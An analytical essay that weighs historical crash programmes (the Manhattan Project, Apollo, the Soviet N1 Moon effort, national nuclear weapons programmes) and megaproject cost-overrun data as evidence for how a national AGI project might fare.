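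Estimates from the time were more hopeful than Wellerstein's. Physicists told Bush's reviewers that the chance of the uranium exploding was 95% or better, and Bush saw a good chance of having bombs by mid-1945. Bush was asking for money and did not foresee the trouble with plutonium, so his optimism should probably be discounted somewhat. Still, the estimates suggest that the main risks were time and cost. Wellerstein's long odds seem right for finishing before the war ended, but less clearly right for building a bomb at all.

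He also objects that a small group made the project's decisions without outside audit, and that officials kept dissenting scientists from making their case to the people they wanted to persuade. He would accept another Manhattan Project only against a threat comparable to a Nazi bomb, and he considers Apollo the more realistic model because it was at least compatible with democratic institutions. Advocates of a national AGI project see such a threat in China, but the scientists of 1942 believed just as sincerely that Germany was racing to build a bomb, and it turned out not to be.

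### The Soviet Moon programme

The Soviet Union also tried to land a person on the Moon in the 1960s, but did not admit it until 1989. In 1961 it looked like the favourite, having launched the first satellite and the first man into space. But its leaders only committed themselves to a landing in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy did. They gave the landing to Sergei Korolev, the country's leading rocket designer, and at the same time gave a flight around the Moon to a rival, Vladimir Chelomei, who had his own rocket.

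Soviet rocketry was divided among design bureaus, state engineering organisations whose chiefs competed for money and patrons in the party and the military. Valentin Glushko, who ran the best engine bureau, quarrelled with Korolev about which fuel to use and refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to a designer of aircraft engines, Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose rocket engines were much smaller. As a result, the first stage of the Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, needed 30 engines, while the first stage of the American Saturn V needed five. Korolev died in January 1966, and his successor had less influence. NASA also had difficult contractors, but under Webb it held the budget and could overrule them.

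NASA fired each Saturn V first stage on a test stand before it flew. To save time and money, Soviet engineers never built a stand for the complete first stage of the N1. They also could not test the engines that were going to fly, because some of the valves worked only once, so they fired a sample from each batch and flew the rest untested. All 30 engines therefore ran together for the first time at the first launch, in February 1969. That launch and the three that followed all failed before the first stage had finished firing. The second rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The Soviet government halted the programme in 1974 and formally cancelled it two years later.

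Estimates of the Soviet lunar programme's cost cluster around 4 billion roubles. At the official exchange rate this was less than a fifth of what Apollo cost, though that rate is a bad guide to what roubles could buy. Lack of money probably explains the missing test stand, and the feud with Glushko explains the N1's 30 engines, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the rocket's failure. More launches might also have fixed the N1, since new rockets often fail at first. But by 1974 the Americans had already won the race to the Moon, and the Soviet government had little to gain from coming second.

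Two states set out to land people on the Moon in the 1960s, and one succeeded. Two attempts are too few to give a success rate, but anyone who cites Apollo alone leaves out half of them. Soviet secrecy made that mistake easy for twenty years.

### What the two successes had in common

People explaining why the bomb and the Moon landing succeeded tend to cite similar conditions: the basic science was known, the project had a single goal that anyone could check, it got almost everything it asked for, the government was the only customer, and managers tolerated waste. All of these are plausible. But the Soviet Moon programme had the same physics, the same goal, the state as its only customer and a feared rival, and it failed. None of those features is enough to make a project succeed, and the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, would have scored fairly well on a checklist based on the two American projects.

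The argument that such projects depend on known science, which Martin and Halina put first, rests largely on projects that succeeded. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* dates the essential theory of the bomb to about the summer of 1942. Apollo's engineers also had the main principles, although they knew so little about the Moon's surface that some scientists feared a lander would sink into it. NASA settled the question with 21 robotic missions in seven years, which cost about $12 billion in today's money. Engineers plausibly do better when they are not waiting for a discovery, but measuring how much this matters would require checking how many crash programmes failed after starting without the science.

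The evidence that a single goal and a single customer mattered is slightly better, because Stine compares the two projects with a less successful one. Federal energy research after 1973 cost $118 billion over 35 years, in 2008 dollars, against $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for the bomb. It had to serve several goals that sometimes conflicted, and private buyers had to want the results. Mowery and his co-authors, quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*, similarly argue that neither the bomb nor the Moon landing needed large numbers of people and firms to adopt anything. But energy research also had less money in any one year and responded to a less frightening threat, so this comparison cannot show which difference made it less successful.

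Cases that went badly support priority more than any other factor. Bush wrote in 1942 that without the highest priority nobody could predict when bombs would be ready, and that the delays might make the project useless for the war. Groves got that priority. Apollo's funding grew tenfold in its first few years and peaked in 1966, when the hard design problems needed solving. The Planetary Society observes that few NASA programmes since have had the money when they needed it, and that most of those without it missed their original schedules. The Soviet programme started late and skimped on testing. However, "near-unlimited" overstates Apollo's priority, since Webb turned down extra money and the programme still met Kennedy's deadline.

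Tolerance of waste has the weakest support of any item on the list, because the evidence comes only from successful projects, and mostly from one. The Manhattan Project paid for rival methods on a huge scale, whereas NASA settled on a single Moon rocket. The Soviet Union also had plenty of duplication, with two bureaus pursuing separate lunar projects on different rockets. Groves could make competing plants supply one another because they all answered to him, while Korolev could not make Glushko build an engine. Perhaps duplication helps only when one person has the authority to combine the competing efforts or shut some down, though that is also a guess from very few cases.

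## What the data on thousands of large projects show, and how overruns are measured

Nobody has counted all the crash programmes that governments have attempted. The closest substitute is data on large projects in general. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher at Oxford, began collecting it in the 1990s after discovering that nobody could tell him how often such projects deliver what their planners promise. He and his colleagues spent five years on the first 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, and published the results in 2002. They later added dams, power plants, Olympic Games, computer systems and rockets, collecting some figures themselves and taking others from earlier studies. By 2016 their published sample had grown to 2,062 projects, and by 2023 the whole database held more than 16,000 from 136 countries. Alexander Budzier, one of Flyvbjerg's co-authors, now has data on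 more than 22,000, according to the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

Outsiders can't check these figures, because the database is private. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, agree that researchers should ideally publish their data, but explain that the people who supply it often insist on confidentiality. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, points out that some earlier researchers at least listed the projects they had studied. Flyvbjerg owns a consultancy that advises governments on large projects, and Budzier runs it, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. That interest is a good reason to want the data open, though it isn't evidence of error.

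### Half on budget, one in 200 on everything

Just under half of the 16,000 projects came in on budget, and about 8.5% came in on budget and on time, the journalist Dan Gardner, who wrote a book with Flyvbjerg, told Mind Tools (2023). Only about 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners promised. The Project Management Institute gives almost the same figures for the larger database.

On budgets alone, this is better than Flyvbjerg's older and still widely quoted figure, that nine out of ten megaprojects overrun. That figure matches the original transport projects, 86% of which went over budget. The later database covers many more types of project, some of which keep to their budgets much better than railways do.

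The 0.5% is surprisingly low, since it implies that only about one in 17 projects that met both their budget and their deadline also delivered their benefits. The figure is probably based on far fewer than 16,000 projects, because data on benefits is scarce. Of the 2,062 projects in the published sample, only 327 had figures for both costs and benefits.

Missing a target is also different from failing. A railway that costs 2% more than estimated counts as over budget, as does one that costs three times the estimate. Budzier gives the example of the Sydney Opera House, which was extremely late and over budget but is now one of the most recognisable buildings in the world. He contrasts it with an accounting system on which a German supermarket company spent half a billion euros. The system went live on time and won industry awards, but 15 months later a new chief executive scrapped it because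 it didn't suit the business.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both cost more than planned on most available baselines, so both would be among the 91.5% of projects that missed their budget or their deadline. Using 8.5% as the success rate of big projects therefore means counting the two most famous successes as failures.

### The study of 2,062 public investments

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, tested whether planners' forecasts for public investments are accurate. The projects they studied date from 1927 to 2013 and span 104 countries, though most are in the United States and Europe. For each project, they divided the actual construction cost by the estimate at the decision to build, after removing inflation. Where they could, they also divided the actual benefits in the first year of operation by the forecast. They discarded about a quarter of the cost data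 and half of the benefit data as unreliable, often because they couldn't tell which year's prices a figure used.

| Project type | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Projects with benefit data | Average benefit shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% (85% in the text) | 84 | 11% |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | 74 | 34% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | 23 | 19% |
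| Power plants | 100 | 36% | 23 | 6% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | 20 | 1% |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | 26 | 4% |
| Roads | 869 | 24% | 532 | 4% |

The article gives the average overrun for dams as 85% in its text but 96% in its table. ENR's *Study*, a news report on the research, repeats the 85%. The overall average of 39% only works out with the 96% figure, so the 85% is probably a mistake.

Planners underestimated costs, on average, for all eight project types, and their estimates didn't improve over 86 years. They forecast benefits fairly well for most types. For rail, they greatly underestimated costs and overestimated benefits, and the two errors compound. Suppose planners expect a railway to return €2 for every €1 it costs. If costs are 40% higher than forecast and benefits are 34% lower, it will return 2 × 0.66 / 1.40, or about 94 cents. A road with the same forecast and the average errors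 for roads would still return €1.55.

The cost overruns also have a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes are far more common than under a normal curve. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal curve. It was 6.5 for the benefit figures and 724 for the cost figures. In a sample of 1,603 projects, a kurtosis of 724 means that a single project accounts for at least 45% of the variance, the usual measure of spread.

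### Why the average misleads

*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Gardner, includes a later table covering 25 types of project. The energy writer Friedemann quotes many of its figures in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Nuclear waste storage has the highest average cost overrun, at 238%, followed by the Olympic Games at 157% and nuclear power plants at 120%. Solar power has the lowest, at 1%. Electricity transmission lines and wind farms have the next lowest, according to *How big energy projects get done*, a review of the book. Nuclear plants also take 65% longer to build than planned, and Flyvbjerg earlier reported a preliminary figure of 45% for dams.

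An average overrun of 157% describes the Olympics reasonably well, because 76% of Games go at least 50% over budget. An average is a poor guide to IT projects, though. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, from strategy+business, reports that only 18% of them overran by more than half, but that these went over by 447% on average. If the other 82% had all finished exactly on budget, the mean overrun for IT would still have been 0.18 × 447%, or about 80%. Adding 80% to every IT budget would give most projects far more than they need and still leave the worst ones far short.

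The median overrun, the middle value when projects are ranked by overrun, is a better guide than the mean to what usually happens. Britain's National Infrastructure Commission reported a mean overrun of 95% and a median of 47% for 128 nuclear plants with pressurised-water reactors, the most common kind. But the median does not show how large the worst overruns are, so a government that could not afford a very large overrun would need to know the whole distribution.

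Averages within the tail are unreliable too. In 2014 Flyvbjerg wrote that one in six large IT projects was an outlier, with an average overrun of 200%. The share in the book is almost the same, at 18%, but the average overrun is more than twice as high. He may have defined outliers differently, but we would also expect an increase if a few extreme projects determine the average and a larger sample includes some worse ones.

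### Choosing the baseline

Cost estimates tend to rise as planning proceeds. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) tracked this for roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in the Netherlands. Estimated costs rose by an average of 63.4% between the first estimate and the formal decision to build. For the 37 projects with enough data on later stages, the estimate rose another 19.7% before construction started, and the final cost was 4.5% lower than that last estimate.

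Applied to a project that planners first price at €100 million, these averages give the following results.

| Baseline | Estimate | Overrun at a final cost of €187 million |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | €100 million | 87% |
| Formal decision to build | €163 million | 14% |
| Start of construction | €196 million | −4.5% |

A minister could say that this project finished under budget and an opponent that its cost had nearly doubled, and both would be telling the truth. Chaining the averages together gives only a rough guide, because they may not all come from the same projects. Apollo's estimate also rose before approval, when James Webb roughly doubled his managers' figure before sending it to the vice president.

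In a 2018 article that called Flyvbjerg's findings "fake news", the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticized him for measuring overruns from the estimate at the decision to build. They argued that this baseline inflates overruns. Governments approve projects at different stages, and no international standard sets how detailed that estimate must be. They preferred to measure from the budget in the contract, which comes later and is usually higher.

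Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget is suitable for judging whether a contractor did what it agreed to do. But they wanted to know whether politicians had good information when they approved a project, and the contract budget didn't exist yet at that point. They also pointed out that Love himself had found overruns in 95% of 58 Australian transport projects, even when measuring from the contract.

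Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had also cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most projects finish close to their announced cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the institute had no early cost data for 68% of its projects and assumed none of them had overrun early on. Its researchers also removed 56 of the 542 projects in their main dataset as outliers, which discards much of what they were trying to measure if the distribution of overruns has a fat tail.

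Flyvbjerg's baseline is better for deciding whether to approve a crash programme, because that decision has to rest on the estimate available at the time. Even this baseline may be too late. In 24 of the 78 Dutch projects, construction began in the same year as the formal decision or earlier, so the real decision had presumably been made before the formal one. Cantarelli and colleagues mention two case studies in which the overrun was four to five times larger when measured from the informal decision.

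Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui have a point about comparing like with like. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* observes that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one that planners first costed, since the owners have usually changed the design. Some of the extra money may have bought a better bridge, for example, but it still counts as an overrun because nobody approved that bridge at the higher price.

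### Whether the projects were worth building

Neither side in this dispute can judge a project's worth from cost overruns alone. Flyvbjerg and Bester think their figures for costs and benefits together come close to showing whether a project was a good idea, and they conclude that biased forecasts probably lead governments to build projects they should never have started. Välilä (2024) disagrees in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*.

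The database measures the benefits of a transport project by demand, such as the number of passengers in the first year. Suppose each passenger brings a benefit worth *w*, planners forecast *F* passengers, and *Q* passengers turn up. The ratio of actual to forecast benefits is then *wQ/wF* = *Q/F*, so researchers can measure the forecasting error without knowing *w*. But they need *w* to compare the benefits with the costs.

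In the harsher of the study's two sets of overall averages, costs are 43% above forecast and benefits are 17% below. This set gives every project type equal weight, so six bus projects count as much as 869 roads. Suppose two projects each have a forecast cost of €100 million, but the first has forecast lifetime benefits of €300 million and the second €120 million. With average errors, both cost €143 million. The first delivers benefits of €249 million and is well worth its cost, while the second delivers about €100 million and loses €43 million. The database would show identical errors for both. A project with these errors breaks even only if its forecast benefits were at least 1.72 times its forecast cost.

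The data also leaves out the costs of running and maintaining a project, effects on people who don't use it, and any growth in demand after the first year. On the last point, Flyvbjerg and Bester reasonably answer that projects with a poor first year rarely catch up. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, its passenger numbers were 45% of the forecast for the opening year, and they had not caught up after 20 years. This supports using the first year to measure forecasting errors, but *w* is still missing.

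Välilä also simulated 1,000 projects with the average errors and a 25-year working life. He chose the forecast first-year benefits at random between 10% and 50% of the construction cost, and the discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits, between 4% and 10%. The benefits exceeded the costs in 87.5% of cases. When he used the errors for bus rapid transit, the worst project type, the benefits exceeded the costs in 51%.

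These percentages depend heavily on the assumed benefits. The middle of both ranges corresponds to forecast lifetime benefits of about 3.5 times the cost, so the simulation mostly starts with projects that look excellent on paper. Välilä, who works for the European Investment Bank, a large lender to infrastructure projects, concedes that the range is somewhat arbitrary and that first-year benefits may well be below 10% of the cost for major infrastructure with a long life. If first-year benefits were between 5% and 20% of the cost, the same calculation would give a net gain in only about a third of cases. The simulation shows that errors of this size are compatible with worthwhile projects, which is all Välilä claims, but it provides little evidence of how many real projects are worthwhile.

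Finding that out requires evaluating projects after they open. England's road agency does this routinely, and Chapman used its public reports to study all 138 major road schemes it completed between 2001 and 2016. Two-thirds of the schemes with data on benefits returned less per pound than forecast, but 93% had benefits at least equal to their costs. These results are unlikely to carry over to megaprojects. Roads had the smallest average overrun of the eight types in the 2021 study, half of these schemes cost about £21 million or less, and the agency was evaluating its own work, though under outside audit. But most projects in a group can evidently return less than forecast and still be worth building.

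### What the samples leave out

Flyvbjerg and Bester included every project for which they had reliable data, and they admit that the sample is not representative. They think the sample makes large projects look better than they are. Well-run projects tend to keep better records, and managers of badly run projects have a reason to keep their records private. Even managers who cooperate can choose the most flattering of several estimates.

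Chapman's results suggest the opposite. The English schemes had an average overrun of 10.4% and a median of 2.4%, compared with an average of 24% for roads in the 2021 study. This may be because England is better than most countries at building roads. It also seems to have improved, since the median went from 11% over budget in the first half of the period to 6% under in the second. But Chapman studied every scheme, whereas Flyvbjerg and Bester can only argue about the direction of the bias in their sample.

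A more serious gap for judging crash programmes is that overruns can be measured only for finished projects, because a cancelled project has no final cost to compare with the estimate. This probably matters little for roads, which governments usually finish once they have started, but it matters a great deal for programmes like the Soviet Moon rocket, which was cancelled. A sample of completed projects therefore has survivorship bias, which is worst for the kinds of project that governments most often cancel.

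The published samples also include almost nothing resembling a crash programme. The first covered only transport. The eight project types in the 2021 study include no weapons, spacecraft, laboratories or computer systems, and 54% of the projects with cost data are roads. The full database does include defence and aerospace, both with fat tails, and one of the book's examples is NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, which went 450% over budget. But most defence projects are ordinary purchases, and because the list of projects isn't public, nobody outside Flyvbjerg's team can say how many were crash programmes. Flyvbjerg names the Manhattan Project and Apollo as the ventures that took project costs from millions into billions, but he mentions them as historical background and gives no overrun for either.

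Even a complete list would not show how often crash programmes reach their technical goal, because the database measures costs, schedules and benefits. This gap matters little for most of the projects in it. A dam that costs twice its estimate still holds back water, and engineers who start a road can be confident that cars will be able to drive on it. But a crash programme to build a new kind of weapon or an AGI may not work at all, and data on roads and dams don't show how likely it is to succeed.

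## Why approved projects cost more than forecast

The data on large projects show that costs usually exceed the estimates made at approval, but not why. Researchers have offered four main explanations. Forecasters may sincerely expect a project to be cheaper, faster or more useful than it turns out to be, which is called optimism bias. They may also deliberately shade their estimates to get a project approved, which is called strategic misrepresentation. Governments may favor projects that look cheap, and so tend to select those whose costs were underestimated by chance. Finally, the project itself may grow after the government commits to it.

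All four explanations predict overruns, so we cannot distinguish between them by the size of the average overrun. They differ in what they predict about forecasters' private beliefs and about the proposals that nobody built.

| Explanation | What the forecaster privately expects | Estimates for rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism bias | The published cost | Also too low |
| Strategic misrepresentation | More than the published cost | Also too low |
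| Selection at approval | The published cost | Too high on average |
| Growth after commitment | The published cost, for the original design | About right for the original design |

### Error or lie?

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) makes the best-known case that deception is the main cause of low forecasts. It compares the final construction costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates at the decision to build, after excluding another 85 projects whose data were doubtful or incomplete. The average overrun was 28%. Among the 111 projects for which the year of that decision was known, there was no significant change in overruns over 70 years.

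"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" infers deception by ruling out other explanations. If the errors were honest mistakes, the paper argues, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates, but 86% of the projects cost more than estimated. If forecasters were merely optimistic, they should have learned from decades of overruns. The remaining explanation is incentives. Engineers and builders get work when a project goes ahead, and cities compete for limited national money, so they all benefit from low estimates.

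Flyvbjerg and colleagues say this is not final proof, and the argument about learning is weaker than it looks. Overruns varied so much that a sample of 111 projects could easily miss a modest improvement, although the later study of 2,062 projects found none either. Experts may also fail to learn, an objection that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo raised in a 2003 debate with Flyvbjerg. A planner may wait ten years to find out how wrong an estimate was, and may have changed jobs by then.

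People underestimate time and costs even when they have nothing to gain by it. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted. They also cite a RAND Corporation study of 44 pioneering chemical plants, whose owners included 3M and DuPont. These companies were spending their own money, but the plants still cost more than twice the first estimates. A year after start-up, about half were producing less than 75% of their intended output. However, managers also compete for their company's capital, so some may have made their forecasts deliberately optimistic too.

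The best evidence of deception comes from people who admitted it. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed American officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transport, and many told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's cost forecast and raised its passenger forecast to please an elected official. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) quotes a British planner who said planners often know the budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, because a high figure makes national funding less likely. These interviews show that deception happens but not how often, and Wachs described most of his evidence as circumstantial.

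The Sydney Opera House gives a rough idea of how large the political part of an overrun can be. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, announced a low budget and had construction start before an election, when the drawings were still incomplete. A later premier said Cahill told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop the project. The architect's son says the published budget was an eighth of the real one. If so, the final cost was about 15 times the published budget but only about twice the real one. The son was defending his father, who had taken the blame, so he may have overstated the real budget.

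Flyvbjerg and Kahneman continued their argument in private and agreed that both optimism and misrepresentation explain the overruns, as Flyvbjerg (2021) recalls in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*. Flyvbjerg expects optimism to dominate when the stakes are low, and misrepresentation to dominate when a minister or chief executive is determined to get the project approved. A national crash programme would clearly be a project of the second kind.

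### Survival of the unfittest

Suppose two cities want national funding for railways that would bring equal benefits. The first city's railway would cost €100 million, and its planners forecast that amount. The second city's would cost €130 million, but its planners forecast €90 million. The government funds the second, ends up with a 44% overrun and never builds the cheaper railway.

Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest". When projects are otherwise equal, those with the most flattering estimates win approval and then have the largest overruns and benefit shortfalls. But projects often differ in merit too. If the second railway really cost €60 million, it would deserve to win even if its planners had claimed €45 million. Competition favours bad projects only when differences in the honesty of the estimates outweigh differences in the projects' merit.

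### How honest estimates produce overruns

The same competition causes overruns even if every planner is honest and the estimates are right on average. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved this with a simple model. Planners forecast the payoff of each proposal, and across all proposals their errors average zero. The government is more likely to build a project if its forecast is high. Among the projects it builds, forecasts therefore exceed true payoffs on average, because an error in a project's favour helps to get it approved. Errors in the other direction mostly belong to projects that the government turned down, and nobody learns what those would have cost.

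Suppose that every project really costs 100 and that planners are equally likely to estimate 70, 100 or 130. The government builds a project only if the estimate is 100 or less.

| Estimate | Decision | True cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Build | 100 | 43% |
| 100 | Build | 100 | 0% |
| 130 | Reject | 100 | Nobody finds out (it would be −23%) |

The built projects overrun by about 21% on average, although nobody was biased. A small part of this comes from using percentages. The same error is a larger percentage of a low estimate than of a high one, so the average overrun would have been about 7% even if the government had built all three. In money, the errors on all three would cancel out, but the two built projects cost 200 against estimates totalling 170, or 18% more.

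A government that responds to overruns by demanding lower estimates makes the overruns worse. If every project will cost 100 and the government builds only those estimated at 70, each one overruns by 43%. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In another experiment, bidders lost money in groups of six or seven but made money in groups of three or four.

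Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated this effect using 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and picked the 100 proposals that then seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, costs exceeded forecasts by about 15% on average, and forecasts overstated benefits by about the same percentage. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures were about 30%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of a realistic size.

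This result refutes the claim that honest errors would have balanced out among the 258 projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau seem right to say that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. Their simulation shows selection at its strongest, because it ranks projects strictly by apparent value. Governments choose projects for many other reasons, and some studies have found that the benefit-cost ratio hardly affects their choices.

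The record of railways is also hard to explain by selection. In Flyvbjerg's early data, rail planners overestimated passenger numbers by 106% on average, more than three times the error in benefits that the simulation produced with a standard deviation of 50%. Selection does not explain why estimates failed to improve, either. If better methods had narrowed the estimates in the example to 90, 100 and 110, the average overrun would have fallen to under 6%. Selection probably accounts for a good part of the average overrun, but I would be surprised if it accounted for most of the overrun on railways.

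### Growth after an early commitment

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, tracked when costs rose for projects in Sweden's national transport plans from 2010 to 2022. Estimates rose by almost 60% on average between when a project first appeared in a plan and when it was ready for construction. For half of the projects, the increase was 20% or less, so a minority with very large increases accounts for much of the average. Costs hardly rose after the final go-ahead. The 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022 cost an average of 4% more than the estimate at that stage, with a median of 1%. The Dutch projects showed much the same pattern.

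The Swedish government formally has three chances to drop a project before construction starts, but each new plan drops fewer than a handful and often none. The real decision therefore comes when a project first enters the plan, before engineers have settled the design or tested the soil. Eliasson calls this lock-in, and thinks it also pushes costs up afterwards. A town whose cooperation the project needs can demand extras, because everyone knows the government won't cancel. Project managers care more about getting the project built than about finding a cheaper design. Local backers also have more reason to understate the cost at the start, since nobody is likely to reconsider the project when the real figure emerges.

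The small overrun after the final go-ahead fits the selection model quite well. The government rejects almost nothing at that stage, so an accidental underestimate no longer helps a project win approval. The small overrun also suggests that engineers' costing methods are not the main problem, because bad methods would have made the late estimates too low as well. Eliasson, who is affiliated with the Swedish Transport Administration, adds that the agency has no particular incentive to understate costs, since its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects.

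Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who also objected to Flyvbjerg's baseline, put more weight on changes to the project itself. Forster (2018) reports in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* that they divide researchers into "evolutionists", who blame changes in scope and definition, and "psycho-strategists" like Flyvbjerg, who blame delusion and deceit. They accept that politicians sometimes announce a cost before an election and long before engineers have worked out a design. But they think "error or lie" is a false choice that ignores how complicated these projects are, and that the 2002 study never examined whether the forecasters had a motive to lie.

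The Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, shows why the two camps find it hard to agree. During planning, its promoters added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, at considerable cost. An evolutionist would say that the city paid more because it got a safer railway. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors suspect "salami tactics", in which promoters leave out safety and environmental costs at first and then add them one slice at a time. The two camps disagree about whether the planners knew from the start that they would need the additions.

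Flyvbjerg's broader reply is that planners repeatedly underestimate changes of scope, and that this is the root cause of overruns. He is surely right for the purposes of budgeting, because if railways usually grow by 30% after approval, an estimate that leaves out the increase is too low, whatever caused the growth.

Slow projects overrun their budgets more. *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2004) found that the cost overrun was 4.6 percentage points higher for each extra year between the decision to build and the opening. This could be because people add to projects over time. However, duration explained only about 12% of the variation in overruns, and a project that runs into costly problems will also take longer.

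### Telling the explanations apart

Better evidence would have to include proposals that governments rejected. Independent engineers could estimate the cost of every proposal in a competition without knowing which ones had won. If the winning proposals were priced below the engineers' estimates and the rejected ones above them, that would point to selection. If nearly all the proposals were priced below the estimates, that would point to optimism or deception. Internal documents could then distinguish optimism from deception, because a planner who lied about the cost would have a higher private estimate. To test the scope explanation, researchers would need to know how much each change in scope cost, but Eliasson found that Swedish project files rarely record this.

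Another test is whether projects that do not have to compete overrun less, since their planners have less reason to lie and there is less selection. The United States distributes most of its highway money by formula, while railways more often need a grant or a public vote. In the 2002 sample, North American roads overran by 8% on average and railways by 41%. Optimism alone would not obviously produce such a gap, though railways are also harder to build.

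Optimism and misrepresentation call for different precautions. A government can correct for optimism by adding a margin based on how similar projects turned out, much as James Webb did by instinct for Apollo. If promoters are misrepresenting costs, a standard margin may not work for long, because they can lower their figures to allow for it. The government would then need estimators who don't answer to the promoters. Norway introduced outside checks on early estimates for its transport projects, and studies that Eliasson cites found that overruns fell dramatically. The checks could have caught lies, corrected optimism or reduced random errors, so their success doesn't show which of these had caused the overruns.

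Adding the same percentage to every proposal's estimated cost doesn't change which one is selected, because the ranking stays the same. A government should therefore still expect the winner to do worse than estimated, especially if there were many rivals and their estimates were vague. The model applies to any quality the government uses to choose, including the chance that a technology will work at all. Suppose several laboratories each estimate their chance of building AGI within five years, and the government funds the most confident. The winner's true chance is probably lower than its estimate, even if all the laboratories were honest and right on average.

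To counter lock-in, Eliasson proposes that governments investigate more projects than they can afford and publish a list of those that narrowly missed inclusion in the plan, so that everyone can see what cancelling an approved project would pay for. Crash programmes make this difficult. To save time, their managers start building before the design is settled, and a president who has announced a race cannot easily call it off. The Manhattan Project's leaders carried on even after they stopped fearing a German bomb.

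## National nuclear weapons programmes that were slow or failed

The Manhattan Project was one of about twenty attempts by governments to build nuclear weapons. Researchers have listed the failures as well as the successes, so this record, unlike data on roads and dams, can show how often a state reaches a difficult technical goal. However, researchers disagree about which states really tried.

### Counting the attempts

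*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons, though a second summary of the paper gives 16 launches. Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* also lists 17 projects, counting only those in which a country's leaders had decided to pursue the bomb. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) lists 21 states with programmes. Nine of them had acquired weapons by then, and North Korea has since become the tenth.

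| Who counts as having tried | States | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored the idea (Bleek) | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Had a programme (Jo and Gartzke, updated for North Korea) | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Launched a programme (Bleek) | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Leaders decided to pursue the bomb (Hymans) | 17 | 10 | 59% |

Every list has ten successes, so the success rate depends on which failures the researchers include. Some of the 31 countries never went beyond studying the idea, so 32% is too low for states that made a real attempt. About half of those states, or slightly more, seem to have got the bomb. This is much better than the one success in ten that Levin and Maas were prepared to accept for AI sprints, and supporters of a state project could use it to make a stronger argument than the Manhattan Project alone provides.

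The true success rate may be a little lower, because researchers can be tempted to decide that a failed project was never serious. President Tito of Yugoslavia ordered a bomb project in 1974, but the dataset that Hymans adapted listed the work as merely exploratory. Hymans suspects this was because the project failed, and he put it back on the list. He also removed Argentina after concluding from his own research that it never had a weapons project. Jo and Gartzke include Argentina but leave out Libya and Syria. Adding those two would lower the success rate in their data to 43%.

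These figures cover only the technical goal. Secrecy makes budgets hard to check, and the evidence on schedules is patchy. A programme can also lose its purpose after it meets its technical goal. South Africa had its first weapon in 1979, and in 1990 its president ordered officials to dismantle the arsenal.

### The slowdown after 1970

Hymans noticed that all seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded. When he wrote, only three of the ten launched since then had succeeded, and Iran's was still undecided. The early successes took about seven years on average and the later ones about 17. Most experts had expected the opposite, because the science was no longer secret and the equipment had become easier to buy.

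Jo and Gartzke's list includes five early failures that Hymans leaves out or dates later: Germany, Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and Yugoslavia.

| | Started before 1970 | Started in 1970 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, Hymans | 7 of 7 | 3 of 10 |
| Successes, Jo and Gartzke (updated) | 7 of 12 | 3 of 9 |
| Average years to success, Hymans | about 7 | about 17 |
| Average years to success, Jo and Gartzke's start dates | about 8 | about 17 |

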